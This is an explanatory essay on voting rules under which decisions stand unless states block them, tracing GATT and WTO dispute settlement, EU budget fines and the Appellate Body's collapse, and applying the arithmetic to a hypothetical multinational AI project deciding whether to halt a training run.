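# Reverse Qualified Majority Voting and Negative Consensus: Decisions That Stand Unless States Block Them

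## What it means for a decision to stand unless it is blocked

Reverse qualified majority voting and negative consensus are rules under which a proposal takes effect unless enough states reject it. In most international decisions, a proposal fails unless enough states approve it, so delay and disagreement leave things as they are. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses negative consensus to adopt rulings in trade disputes, and the European Union introduced reverse qualified majority voting in 2011 for fines on euro-area governments that break its budget rules.

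Governments that develop advanced AI together would face the same choice of rule. Suppose ten states run a joint AI project, in which they build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) under shared governance. The project's technical body, a group of experts that assesses danger and recommends action, can issue a halt recommendation. This is a finding that a deployment or a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) should stop. The body issues one against a training run. Four governments agree with it, three think the experts are too cautious, two want more evidence first, and one does not reply. Whether the run stops depends on the project's rules for a split like this.

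### Positive votes and reverse votes

The default outcome is what happens if the voting states do nothing or cannot agree. In a positive vote, a proposal fails unless enough states approve it, so the default is the existing state of affairs, which here means that the run goes on. The proposal itself is the default in a reverse vote, and it stands unless enough states reject it. If the threshold is seven votes out of ten, the four governments that side with the experts lose a positive vote but win a reverse one, because the other six are too few to reject the proposal.

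A reverse vote starts with a recommendation from a proposer, such as the European Commission (the EU's executive), a WTO panel or the technical body of an AI project. States then have a fixed time, called the objection window, to reject the proposal before it takes effect. Without this deadline, nobody could tell when a proposal had survived. Opponents will want a long window so they can consult at home and look for allies. But if the proposal concerns an AI training run, a ten-day window also allows ten more days of training, unless the rules suspend the run in the meantime. When the window is short and the threshold for rejection is high, a decision becomes quasi-automatic, meaning that states still formally make it, but it is almost certain to follow once the proposer has acted.

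The number of states needed to block a decision varies. A qualified majority is a threshold set above a bare majority. In the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, it normally means 55% of the voting states representing 65% of their population. EPICENTER's *The EU From cooperation between states to a state in itself* (2024), a think-tank paper, lists the internal market, environmental policy and energy among the fields where it applies. Reverse qualified majority voting keeps the threshold but applies it to blocking a decision instead of approving one. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) describes how a Commission recommendation stands unless the Council rejects it by qualified majority before the deadline.

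Consensus also has a positive and a negative version. Under positive consensus, a proposal passes only if no state present formally objects. This is slightly easier to reach than unanimity, in which every state has to vote yes, because a government with doubts can stay silent. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found that the use of consensus had spread widely and abruptly. Under negative consensus, also called reverse consensus, a proposal passes unless every state present agrees to reject it. A single state in favour is enough to pass it, and in a trade dispute that state can be the government that has just won the case.

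### A count with ten states

The blocking coalition is the smallest group of states able to stop a proposal under a given rule. When *n* states have one vote each and all attend, a positive vote that requires *q* approvals can be blocked by *n* − *q* + 1 states, since that leaves the proposal's supporters one vote short. If a reverse vote requires *q* rejections, opponents need *q* states. Antonakakis and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the EU's weighted votes.

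| Rule | States needed to stop the halt | States needed to secure it | Outcome if nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | 10 | Run continues |
| Positive vote of seven | 4 | 7 | Run continues |
| Reverse vote of seven | 7 | 4 | Run halts |
| Negative consensus | 10 | 1 | Run halts |

Both votes have a threshold of seven, but the number of states needed to block a halt rises from four to seven under the reverse vote. Four governments can then secure a halt that the other six oppose, so the rule goes further than ordinary majority voting and lets a minority prevail. On paper, this is the same as requiring four approvals out of ten. In practice, though, the four need not vote, and they can do nothing until the technical body makes a recommendation.

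The EU's qualified majority requires enough states and enough population. In a positive vote, opponents can block a proposal by denying its supporters either one. At least four states must also vote against, which keeps the three largest members from holding a veto between them, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). In a reverse vote, opponents must reach both thresholds themselves, so a few populous states can save a proposal that most governments dislike.

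### Absence and abstention

When some governments do not vote, the result depends on whether the threshold is a share of all members or a share of the votes cast. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) gives the example of a body with 100 members in which 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or are absent. If only votes cast count, the measure passes by 40 to 20, and it would pass even with a two-thirds requirement. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the measure fails because it has 40 of the 51 votes it needs, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

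Vermeule was writing about positive votes, where non-voters help the status quo. In a reverse vote with a threshold fixed on the full membership, they help the proposal. If three of the ten states stay away and the rest split six to one, the six fall one vote short of the required seven, whether they are trying to adopt a halt in a positive vote or block one in a reverse vote. If the rule counted only votes cast, those six would hold 86% and win in both cases, so the drafters of a reverse vote have to choose between full membership and votes cast or risk losing most of its effect. Negative consensus depends only on the states present, so a lone supporter of the proposal has to attend for it to stand.

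Staying away can also be politically useful. Jeremy Bentham, whom Vermeule quotes, complained of the legislator who avoids a vote on a bad measure so that "his duty is betrayed, but his reputation is not compromised". Where absence works as a no, a member can help defeat a proposal and claim to have been busy elsewhere. Under a reverse vote, absence helps the proposal's supporters instead. A government that privately wants a halt, but does not want to offend a partner or its own AI companies, can fail to reply, while governments that want the run to continue must say so on the record. Vermeule thinks hiding a position this way can even be desirable when the pressure on a voter comes from a narrow interest group and not from the public at large.

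### Why the default gives power to the proposer

The default outcome affects what gets proposed as well as what passes. The standard account is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which studies local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, puts a single budget to the voters, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a fall-back level already set by law. The official wants as large a budget as possible and the voters would prefer a smaller one, but nobody else can propose an alternative. Each voter therefore compares the proposal with the fall-back rather than with their ideal budget.

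Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is 100 and the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is 60, the voter will accept anything up to 140, which is as far from the ideal as 60 is. If the fall-back is zero, the voter will accept up to 200. In general, with an ideal point *m* and a fall-back *r* below it, the official can obtain a budget of 2*m* − *r*, so a lower fall-back lets the official obtain more. If the fall-back equals the voter's ideal, the official can obtain nothing beyond that ideal.

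Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the old one's condition. In their model, the old bridge's condition matters because voters with a terrible bridge will approve an extravagant replacement. They proposed testing the model in Oregon, where the sum a school district could raise without a vote depended on its 1916 tax base, increased by 6% a year. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts that happened to have a low base in 1916 would spend more. In 1978 they were still working on the statistics to test this prediction.

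Their referendum is a positive vote, so the fall-back is both what voters get by rejecting the proposal and what they get by failing to act. A reverse vote separates the two. A government weighing a halt still has to compare it with the run that a successful rejection would allow to continue, but if the governments do nothing, they get the halt. The proposer also needs the acquiescence of different states. Imagine that the ten governments differ in the longest halt they would prefer to no halt at all: one month for the most reluctant, two for the next, and so on up to ten. A technical body that wants the longest halt it can get would then ask for the following:

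- under unanimity, one month, because the most reluctant state must agree;
- under a positive vote of seven, four months, which seven states would accept and beyond which only six would;
- under a reverse vote of seven, seven months, which six states would reject and beyond which a seventh would join them;
- under negative consensus, ten months, because only the keenest state has to hold out.

These numbers match the blocking coalitions in the table because the proposer has to satisfy the last state that opponents would need to recruit to block the decision. In *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis*, Seng and Biesenbender (2012) applied similar reasoning to EU fines and concluded that the reverse vote would let the Commission propose stricter measures.

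Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes a single vote, no amendments, no bargaining among voters, and a proposer who knows exactly what everyone will accept. A technical body that expected to make many recommendations, and needed governments to renew its budget, would have reason to ask for less than the most they would accept. If the states could substitute a milder measure of their own, it would also have less power over them. In another respect, a technical body would have more power than the official in the model. The official has no control over the fall-back, whereas a technical body writes the assessment from which governments learn how dangerous it would be to continue. The body can benefit from this even if it is sincere.

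### Decision costs, exploitation costs and vetoes

A voting rule that makes it easier to reach decisions also makes it easier for any given state to be outvoted. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) look for a system that allows efficient decisions and still protects members' legitimate interests, and they find every existing one unsatisfactory in some way. They distinguish decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, from exploitation costs, the losses a state suffers when others outvote it. In a passage quoted by Forethought, they point out that a higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had written about decision costs earlier, in a chapter available on Econlib, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, which attributes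 these costs to the work of reconciling choices that people have already made separately.

Reversing a seven-vote requirement moves a group a long way along this scale, as far as cutting the threshold to four would. States have dealt with delay in less drastic ways. From 1964 to 1973, Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a global satellite system, worked under interim agreements that let the United States carry key decisions without unanimity if members with another 12.5% of the votes joined it. After 60 days of deadlock, 8.5% was enough for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. This lowered the threshold, but a proposal still failed unless it got the required votes.

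On security and money, states mostly keep their vetoes, even though this makes decisions harder to reach. A Forethought note finds the strictest voting rules in these fields and in treaty amendments. NATO decides by unanimity, as does the EU on tax and security, and the International Monetary Fund requires 85% of votes to change members' quotas, which gives the United States alone an effective veto. The note is informal and draws heavily on conversations with language models, but the EU part is easy to confirm. Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) says unanimity is still the treaty default for foreign and security policy, and argues that the usual justifications for it do not outweigh its drawbacks. Abolishing the veto would itself have required unanimity, and SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, reported in 2022 that small and medium-sized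 members resisted a change because they feared being regularly outvoted.

A less obvious reason for vetoes is that nobody can force a sovereign state to comply. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* presents a model in which countries follow a collective decision only if it suits them, and unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. Enforcement would be especially difficult for a halt, since a government that lost the vote might have the computers on its own territory. Outvoted states can also leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weaker states.

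It is doubtful that inaction on a dangerous training run is safe and exploits nobody, although the argument so far assumes this. Under a positive vote of seven, four governments that want the run to continue can expose the other six to a risk those six have voted to end. Under a reverse vote of seven, four governments that want a halt can make the other six bear the expense of idle computers and perhaps fall behind rivals. Either rule lets a minority harm a majority, so the case for the reverse vote depends on whether a mistaken halt does less harm than a mistaken continuation, and on how far governments trust the technical body to judge which of the two would be the mistake.

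States have accepted reverse defaults most readily where each had little at stake. Several shipping treaties of the 1970s use "tacit acceptance". According to the IMO (the United Nations shipping agency), this means a technical amendment enters into force on a set date unless a specified number of parties object first. Amendments had previously needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which caused long delays. Under one clause in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, governments have twelve months to object, it takes a third of them to stop an amendment, and any that refuse it are exempt. A joint AI project could not exempt dissenters, because a shared training run cannot stop for some members and continue for others.

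## How negative consensus replaced the veto in trade disputes

Governments first settled trade disputes under positive consensus and later under negative consensus, but expert panels did much the same work under both. Until the WTO opened in 1995, governments used the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that had applied since 1948. A government that believed another was breaking the agreement could ask for a panel, usually of three or five trade experts, who heard both sides and wrote a report resembling a court judgment. The report became binding only if the member governments adopted it by positive consensus, so the losing government could block it.

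### A veto at every step

The loser's veto over the report was one of several. Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, describes a process that was voluntary throughout. A defendant could also stop the other members from appointing a panel and, if it ignored a ruling, from authorising trade sanctions against it.

A dispute over American patent law shows how blocking worked. Section 337 of the US Tariff Act let companies challenge imported goods for patent infringement under a procedure that did not apply to goods made in the United States. The European Community, a forerunner of the EU, complained, and a panel ruled that the law discriminated against imports. In May 1989 the United States blocked the panel's report for the fourth time. *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Report on Section 337 Proceedings* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that the United States was still raising legal points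 the panel had already rejected.

When the report came up for the fifth time, on 22 June, the American delegate gave a franker reason. He told the GATT Council that it would be hypocritical to let the others adopt a report that his government could not carry out. The Europeans thanked him for his honesty but complained that the ruling's status was unresolved. The chairman took note of the discussion and put the matter on the next agenda.

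*U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law* (Raghavan, 1989) records that the same meeting adopted several other reports. The United States accepted a ruling against its sugar quotas. Norway reluctantly accepted one against its restrictions on apples and pears, although more than 200,000 people had signed a petition against adoption. Canada, however, blocked a report on a timber tariff case that it had brought against Japan and lost. New Zealand and Australia shared Canada's doubts about the panel's reasoning, so not every block was a losing defendant's attempt to protect itself.

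The United States eventually allowed the Section 337 report to be adopted, but this changed little at first. *Negotiating the Review of the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* (Zimmermann, 2006) lists it among five adopted reports that the losing governments would not carry out until they saw the results of the trade negotiations then under way.

### How often governments blocked reports

For the whole GATT period, the WTO counts 317 requests for consultations, the first formal step in a dispute, and 136 reports by panels and working groups. Members adopted 96 of the reports, about seven in ten, under a rule that let the losing party block any of them. The WTO lists 41 as not adopted, although 96 and 41 add up to 137, not 136. Members considered 28 of the 41 without adopting them, never considered nine, and "took note" of two. The parties disagreed about whether the other two had been adopted.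 The 28 are the closest to a count of blocked reports, though the losing party may not always have been the one that objected.

Earlier counts are lower, partly because nobody had officially defined a GATT dispute, as the WTO's *GATT disputes* explains. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, found 207 complaints up to the end of 1989. Their study is still the more informative one because they also traced what the losing governments did. Of the 88 complaints that reached a ruling, the complainant won 68, and the outcome is known for 67 of those:

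| What happened after a ruling of violation, 1948–1989 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Defendant removed the measure because of the ruling | 37 |
| Measure ended for other reasons | 8 |
| Defendant removed or changed part of it | 15 |
| No correction, or the complainant gave in to pressure | 7 |

Sixty of the 67 therefore ended at least partly in the complainant's favour. The classification is somewhat generous, because the partial successes include a case about American tax breaks for exporters. The United States blocked the report in that case for four years, then passed a new law that left much of the problem in place.

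According to Hudec, governments cooperated with a procedure they could veto because they wanted it to work. They expected to bring complaints of their own, and the membership strongly believed that every member was entitled to an impartial hearing. He thinks losing governments felt the pressure of that belief even when they had blocked formal adoption of a ruling. A ruling could also be politically useful at home, since a minister who removed a popular trade barrier could blame GATT.

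The figures still understate the harm the veto did, because they exclude complaints that governments never brought. Some were not worth pursuing against a defendant who could block them. Hudec and colleagues found that in the first three decades complainants dropped about 4% of cases because of deadlock or pressure from the defendant, compared with 20% in the 1980s. Over the same period, the share of violation rulings with a positive outcome fell from 100% to 83%. Part of this decline came from the system's success, as governments with more confidence in it used it to challenge measures with powerful domestic support.

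The veto may also have affected what panels wrote. Adinolfi (2019), in *Procedural rules in WTO dispute settlement in the face of the crisis*, notes the concern that panellists who needed the losing party's consent would let political considerations influence their legal analysis. Some defended the veto because a government that had agreed to a ruling seemed more likely to carry it out.

In GATT's last years, blocking became much more common. Hudec found that governments failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 rulings, including six of the last nine. In October 1993, the trade news service SUNS (1993) reported that governments had allowed the adoption of only one of the panel reports circulated in 14 pending cases. By then they had agreed to give up the veto in the future WTO. Hudec calls these late vetoes "free" because they could no longer do much harm to a system that was about to disappear.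 If he is right, governments had earlier refrained from blocking rulings under positive consensus mainly because they expected to need the procedure again. They would have less reason to refrain from blocking a decision that they expected to face only once.

### The Uruguay Round bargain

As late as December 1988, two years into the Uruguay Round negotiations that eventually created the WTO, governments intended to keep the veto. Ministers had agreed to make the appointment of panels almost automatic, but they left the adoption of panel reports subject to consensus. According to Hudec, the prevailing view was that disputes went better when defendants took part voluntarily, and that there was little point in forcing rulings on governments that were not ready to accept them. Zimmermann writes that the European Community and Japan saw the dispute procedure mainly as a means of conciliation,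 while the United States and Canada wanted binding legal interpretations.

Within a year, the other governments had changed their minds because of American trade policy. Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which Congress greatly expanded in 1988, provided for sanctions against countries that the United States itself judged to be breaking trade rules or treating its exports unreasonably. The other GATT members called a special Council session to demand a change of policy. The United States replied that it had to protect itself because GATT procedures were too slow and too weak. It complained in particular about the veto, which it was using at the time to block adoption of the Section 337 report.

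The other governments then offered to accept a stricter procedure if the United States agreed to use it instead of acting alone. Negotiators had the basic elements by 1990, but the European Community continued to defend consensus while the United States pressed for automatic adoption. On 19 December 1991 they settled both matters together, reversing the consensus rule and requiring members not to act unilaterally. To secure American agreement, they dropped a proposal that would also have required countries to bring their domestic trade laws into line with the new rules.

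The promise not to act alone became Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU). A member may not decide for itself that another has broken the rules, and it needs authorisation before it retaliates. However, the United States kept Section 301. Hudec reports that the United States suggested a narrow reading of Article 23, which conceded only that unilateral retaliation would be illegal.

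The negotiators also added a right of appeal. Governments were already complaining about the quality of some panel reports, and automatic adoption would make even badly reasoned reports binding. Adinolfi traces the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven legal experts, to this worry. The European Community, the United States and Canada were among its main supporters. The negotiators expected it to hear only exceptional cases, although opponents warned that losers would appeal almost every ruling. Losing governments, which had previously been able to block rulings, now had to persuade the Appellate Body that the panel had made a legal mistake.

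Hudec doubted that any of this showed a new willingness to obey. In his account, the system would almost certainly have broken down soon if the United States had carried out its new law. Governments chose to accept automatic rulings instead, even though the system might then break down later, when a government refused to comply. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that states will adopt a reverse rule on its merits, since a powerful member had to threaten to act alone before the others gave up their veto.

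### The four decisions in the DSU

All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), which normally decides by positive consensus. The Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU) instead applies negative consensus to the decisions that move a case from complaint to retaliation.

| Decision | Deadline | What can prevent or postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a panel (Article 6.1) | Second DSB meeting with the request on its agenda | Consensus against |
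| Adopt a panel report (Article 16.4) | 60 days after circulation | Consensus against, or an appeal |
| Adopt an appeal report (Article 17.14) | 30 days after circulation | Consensus against |
| Authorise retaliation (Article 22.6) | 30 days after the time for compliance ends | Consensus against, or arbitration over the amount |

A complaint begins with consultations. If these fail within 60 days, or 20 days in urgent cases such as disputes over perishable goods, the complainant may request a panel. The defendant can block the request at the first DSB meeting, but at the next one the panel goes ahead unless the DSB "decides by consensus not to establish a panel". Bacchus and Lester (2019), in *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied*, regard the first refusal as a leftover from GATT that adds several weeks of delay and achieves little.

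The parties then have 20 days to agree on panellists, after which either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose. The panel should normally send its final report to the parties within six months of starting work, and should never circulate it to all members more than nine months after being established. Governments get at least 20 days to read the report before the DSB considers it, and any that object must give written reasons at least ten days before the meeting. These objections go on the record but cannot stop adoption. The DSB must adopt the report within the 60 days unless a party appeals or the DSB "decides by consensus not to adopt the report".

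If a party appeals, the DSB cannot consider the panel report for adoption until the appeal is complete, which became a serious weakness once the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. The DSU gives the Appellate Body 60 days, or 90 at most, and limits it to questions of law. The DSB must then adopt the Appellate Body's report within 30 days, again unless every member present agrees to reject it, and the parties must accept the report "unconditionally".

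The losing government should comply at once if it can. If it cannot, it gets a "reasonable period of time", which an arbitrator sets if the parties cannot agree. The guideline is no more than 15 months from adoption. When the period ends without compliance, the two sides have 20 days to negotiate compensation, which is voluntary. After that, the winner can ask the DSB for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The DSB has to grant the request within 30 days of the end of the compliance period, so a winner that negotiates for all 20 days has ten left to get permission.

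Here too, only a consensus can reject the request. But retaliation may not exceed the harm the violation causes, and if the loser disputes the proposed amount, the question goes to arbitration. The arbitrators, who are the original panellists if they are available, should finish within 60 days of the end of the compliance period. The winner may not retaliate in the meantime. Once the arbitrators have ruled, the DSB authorises the approved amount on request, and under Article 22.7 only a consensus can refuse it.

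### Why the winner can always protect the ruling

Under negative consensus, one government's support is enough to adopt a report. At a DSB meeting of 100 governments, 99 cannot reject a report unless the last one joins them, and a government that has just won the case has no reason to do so.

The rule works so well in trade disputes partly because the side that wins before a panel wants the report adopted. If the ruling is mixed, both sides may want to protect parts of it. Even if both parties wanted to reject a report, any other member that liked its reasoning could block the rejection. A technical body's recommendation to halt would have no winning party, so under negative consensus it would need at least one government willing to defend it openly, possibly against all its partners.

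Zimmermann calls the adoption of WTO reports quasi-automatic, though the "quasi" has hardly mattered in practice. In 2019, Adinolfi described rejection by consensus as purely speculative and noted that it had never happened. Members had plenty of opportunities to reject reports, since by mid-2003 they had already adopted them in 89 disputes. In 77 of those disputes, the reports found at least one violation. Members had brought 324 complaints by the end of 2004, and the total has since passed 600.

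Hudec counted about 30 cases a year under the new procedure between January 1995 and May 1998, up from about 16 a year in GATT's last full years. Automatic rulings probably made complaints more attractive, but the WTO agreements also covered services and intellectual property for the first time, so governments could bring complaints under more rules.

### Legal deadlines and actual durations

Although the DSB has little power to delay a report, it cannot adopt one that the panel has not finished. Bacchus and Lester compared the first WTO cases with later ones:

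| Stage | Legal maximum | First ten cases | Ten later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, from establishment to circulation | 9 months (about 274 days) | 226–455 days | 365–1,117 days |
| Appeal, from notice to circulation | 90 days | 57–114 days | 117–170 days |

The later panels are the ten most recent as of November 2019. For appeals, Bacchus and Lester took ten cases starting in January 2015, before vacancies on the Appellate Body began to slow it. All 20 later proceedings exceeded their legal time limits. Panels have remained slow since. One on American steel and aluminium tariffs, which the DSB established at China's request in November 2018, reported in December 2022. Another, on US origin labels for goods from Hong Kong, took 22 months, from February 2021 to December 2022.

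A Korean complaint about American duties on washing machines shows how long each stage of a dispute can take. Korea requested consultations in August 2013. The panel report came 779 days after the DSB established the panel, and 149 of those days passed before the panel had its members. The appeal took another 141 days, and an arbitrator then gave the United States 15 months to comply. That period ended in December 2017, more than four years after Korea's request.

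Bacchus and Lester suggest several reasons for the slowdown. Governments make more claims in each case, panels have more past rulings to consider, and private lawyers play a larger role. Most panellists also have full-time jobs elsewhere. The DSU attaches no consequence to a late report, so its strictest deadlines seem to fall on the governments, which must act within 30 or 60 days of a report, rather than on the experts who write it.

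Even if a case met every deadline, with 60 days of consultations, a year for the panel and appeal, 15 months to comply and 60 days of arbitration, the winner could wait more than two and a half years before it was allowed to retaliate. The DSU has no procedure for suspending the disputed measure in the meantime. Bacchus and Lester therefore complain that governments can get a "free pass" of three years or longer for illegal trade barriers. If a joint AI project copied only the voting rule, a training run could likewise continue while experts worked on their assessment.

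### US–Gambling: what Antigua won

Adoption makes a ruling binding, but the losing government still has to change its laws. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, tested this in a dispute with the United States. Internet betting companies based on the islands had many American customers, but US federal law banned their business. In March 2003 Antigua complained that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services when it joined the WTO's agreement on services, and that the ban broke this promise. The United States replied that it had never meant to make such a promise.

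A panel ruled for Antigua in November 2004. The Appellate Body upheld the main result in April 2005 on narrower grounds. It accepted that the American bans were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown it applied them evenly, because another statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The DSB adopted the rulings 13 days later, and the United States could not have blocked the adoption.

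An arbitrator gave the United States until April 2006 to comply. The United States changed no law and told the other members that its existing laws complied. Antigua had to bring a second case to test that claim, which a panel rejected in March 2007. The DSB adopted the panel's report as well.

Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The United States disputed the amount, and in December 2007 the arbitrators set it at $21 million a year. They reasoned that the United States could have complied by opening only its market for remote betting on horse races, so Antigua could claim only for the loss of that business. Because higher tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua's own consumers and had little effect on the United States, the arbitrators took the unusual step of letting Antigua suspend protection of American intellectual property, such as copyrights,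 up to the same value.

Antigua spent the next five years trying to negotiate a settlement before asking the DSB for formal authorisation. The DSB granted it in January 2013, almost ten years after the first complaint, despite American objections. Meanwhile the United States had begun a separate WTO procedure to withdraw its promise on gambling. It had agreed compensation with larger trading partners, including the EU, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua.

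Antigua had won every vote because of negative consensus. But ten years after the authorisation, it had still not used its right to retaliate or reached a settlement, and the federal bans remained in force.

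## The collapse of the WTO Appellate Body

Antigua could at least get its rulings adopted, but since December 2019 a government that loses before a WTO panel has been able to prevent the adoption vote by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. The negative-consensus rule for adopting reports has not changed. However, WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by positive consensus, and the United States has refused to agree to any new appointments since 2017.

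### How the seats emptied

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. The DSB appoints members for four years and can reappoint them once. It makes both decisions by positive consensus, so any of the WTO's 166 members can block an appointment or reappointment by objecting. Elsewhere in the WTO, governments may vote when they cannot reach consensus, but the founding agreement does not allow this in the DSB, so the other 165 members cannot override the objection. The DSB adopts reports by negative consensus, which means that 165 members together cannot block a report if the remaining member wants it adopted.

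*Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) describes how American pressure on the Appellate Body grew gradually from the early 2000s. Many of the rulings the United States disliked concerned trade remedies, the extra duties that a government puts on imports it considers unfairly cheap or subsidised. The United States first complied with rulings as narrowly as it could, which forced the winners to bring further cases. It then declined to renominate its own Appellate Body members and blocked the reappointment of other countries' members. In 2016, for example, the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea. Under Donald Trump, the United States blocked the selection of any new members.

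Appellate Body members' terms began to expire in June 2017, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a summary by Japan's trade ministry. By 2019 four seats were vacant. A 2019 trade-press report, *U.S. continues block of Appellate Body appointments*, describes a proposal by 73 members to set up a selection committee, with 30 days for nominations and 60 for recommendations. The United States blocked it. The Appellate Body lost its quorum on 11 December 2019, when two more terms had ended and only one member remained. That member left in late 2020. The Biden and second Trump administrations have both continued to block appointments.

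The DSU requires WTO members to fill vacancies as they arise, but it has no fallback if they don't. A departing Appellate Body member does not stay on until a successor arrives, and the WTO's director-general cannot fill the seat, as he or she can when the parties to a dispute cannot agree on panellists. If an appointment fails, the seat stays empty, so the United States has only had to keep objecting. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that Colombia introduced the appointments proposal for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, now with the support of 132 members, and that the United States again refused.

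### Appealing into the void

Diplomats call an appeal to the empty Appellate Body an "appeal into the void". It works as follows:

1. A panel circulates its report, which then awaits adoption by negative consensus.
2. Before the DSB takes up the report, the losing government gives notice of an appeal. It needs nobody's permission.
3. The DSB may not consider the report until the appeal is complete, under Article 16.4 of the DSU.
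4. Nobody can complete the appeal, because the Appellate Body has no members.
5. The negative-consensus vote never comes. The report does not become binding, no compliance period begins, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

By appealing to the empty Appellate Body, a losing government regains the veto it had under GATT, and the veto is now easier to use. Under GATT, the United States had to defend its block of the Section 337 report at one Council meeting after another. Now a single notice of appeal suspends a report for as long as the Appellate Body has no members.

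A dispute over American clean-energy subsidies shows the whole sequence. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered bonus tax credits to renewable energy projects that used only American steel and iron and a rising share of American components. China complained in March 2024, and the DSB established a panel that September. The panel reported on 30 January 2026, after 494 days. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a note for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, points out that the United States did not contest the violations. Its only defence was that the credits protected public morals against unfair Chinese practices.

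The panel rejected this defence. American officials and senators had promoted the law as a way to strengthen energy security and domestic manufacturing, not as a moral measure. Projects that used foreign steel still qualified for the basic credit, which made little sense if the steel was morally objectionable. The bonus rules also excluded steel from Canada and Japan as well as from China. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the measures by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*.

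The United States appealed on 23 February, the day before the DSB was due to consider the report. The chair took the report off the agenda at the start of the meeting, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), a copy of the WTO's own summary. China expressed disappointment but could do nothing more within the procedure. The October date had no legal force because the DSB had never adopted the report.

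Naidu argues that when a government can keep a measure indefinitely by appealing, the quality of its legal defence hardly matters. The case partly supports this, because the United States lost nothing even though it conceded nearly everything. The United States ended a related tax credit for electric vehicles during the case, but it did so through a domestic budget law that reversed much of the previous administration's climate policy.

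By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings into the void, according to a WTO count reported in Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*. The Inflation Reduction Act case and a dispute over European duties on Indonesian steel bring the total to at least 34. Only 11 of the 32 rulings came from complaints against the United States, so other governments have also used this gap, even though they condemn it at every DSB meeting.

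The EU is among them, since both it and Indonesia appealed the steel report in November 2025. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU said that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia a substitute appeal procedure, but that Indonesia had instead appealed an earlier case about raw materials into the void. The EU also said that it did not find the panel's findings persuasive and did not expect other panels to rely on them. A losing government could have made the same objection under GATT, whether or not it had merit.

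Parties can also agree to postpone adoption while they negotiate. A panel circulated its report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026, and in November the DSB agreed, at both countries' request, to postpone the matter again until 17 December. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in another case, under which the DSB would consider the report later under negative consensus unless a party appealed first. The loser has a strong position in such talks because it can still appeal into the void if it dislikes the winner's terms.

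### The American complaints and the replies

The United States accuses the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers. In its view, the body created rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated, reviewed panels' factual findings although the DSU limits appeals to questions of law, and gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide. It also missed its 90-day deadline, let former members finish cases after their terms had ended, and treated its own past decisions as precedent. In October 2026 the United States gave the DSB 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019. FreightWaves' *US steps up campaign to reset WTO Appellate Body* quotes an earlier American charge that such conduct had led members to use the WTO to sue each other instead of negotiating.

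The longest quarrel was over "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping, or selling abroad for less than it charges at home. Suppose a company charges 100 at home and makes two sales to American customers, one at 90 and one at 110. On average it is not dumping. But under zeroing, officials counted the first sale as 10 of dumping and the second as zero instead of minus 10. The company appeared to have dumped by 10 on sales of 200, a margin of 5%, and could face an extra duty. Under the WTO's anti-dumping agreement, panels must accept a government's reading of the text if it is one of several permissible readings. The United States thought this protected zeroing, but the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against it.

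Much of the argument about precedent also arose from zeroing. In 2008, the Appellate Body reversed a panel that had declined to follow the earlier rulings, and said that panels should answer the same legal question in the same way unless they had "cogent reasons" to do otherwise. The United States had some support in the text of the DSU, which does not make past rulings binding. But predictability is also one of the DSU's stated aims, and exporters would have little of it if each panel could decide afresh whether zeroing was legal.

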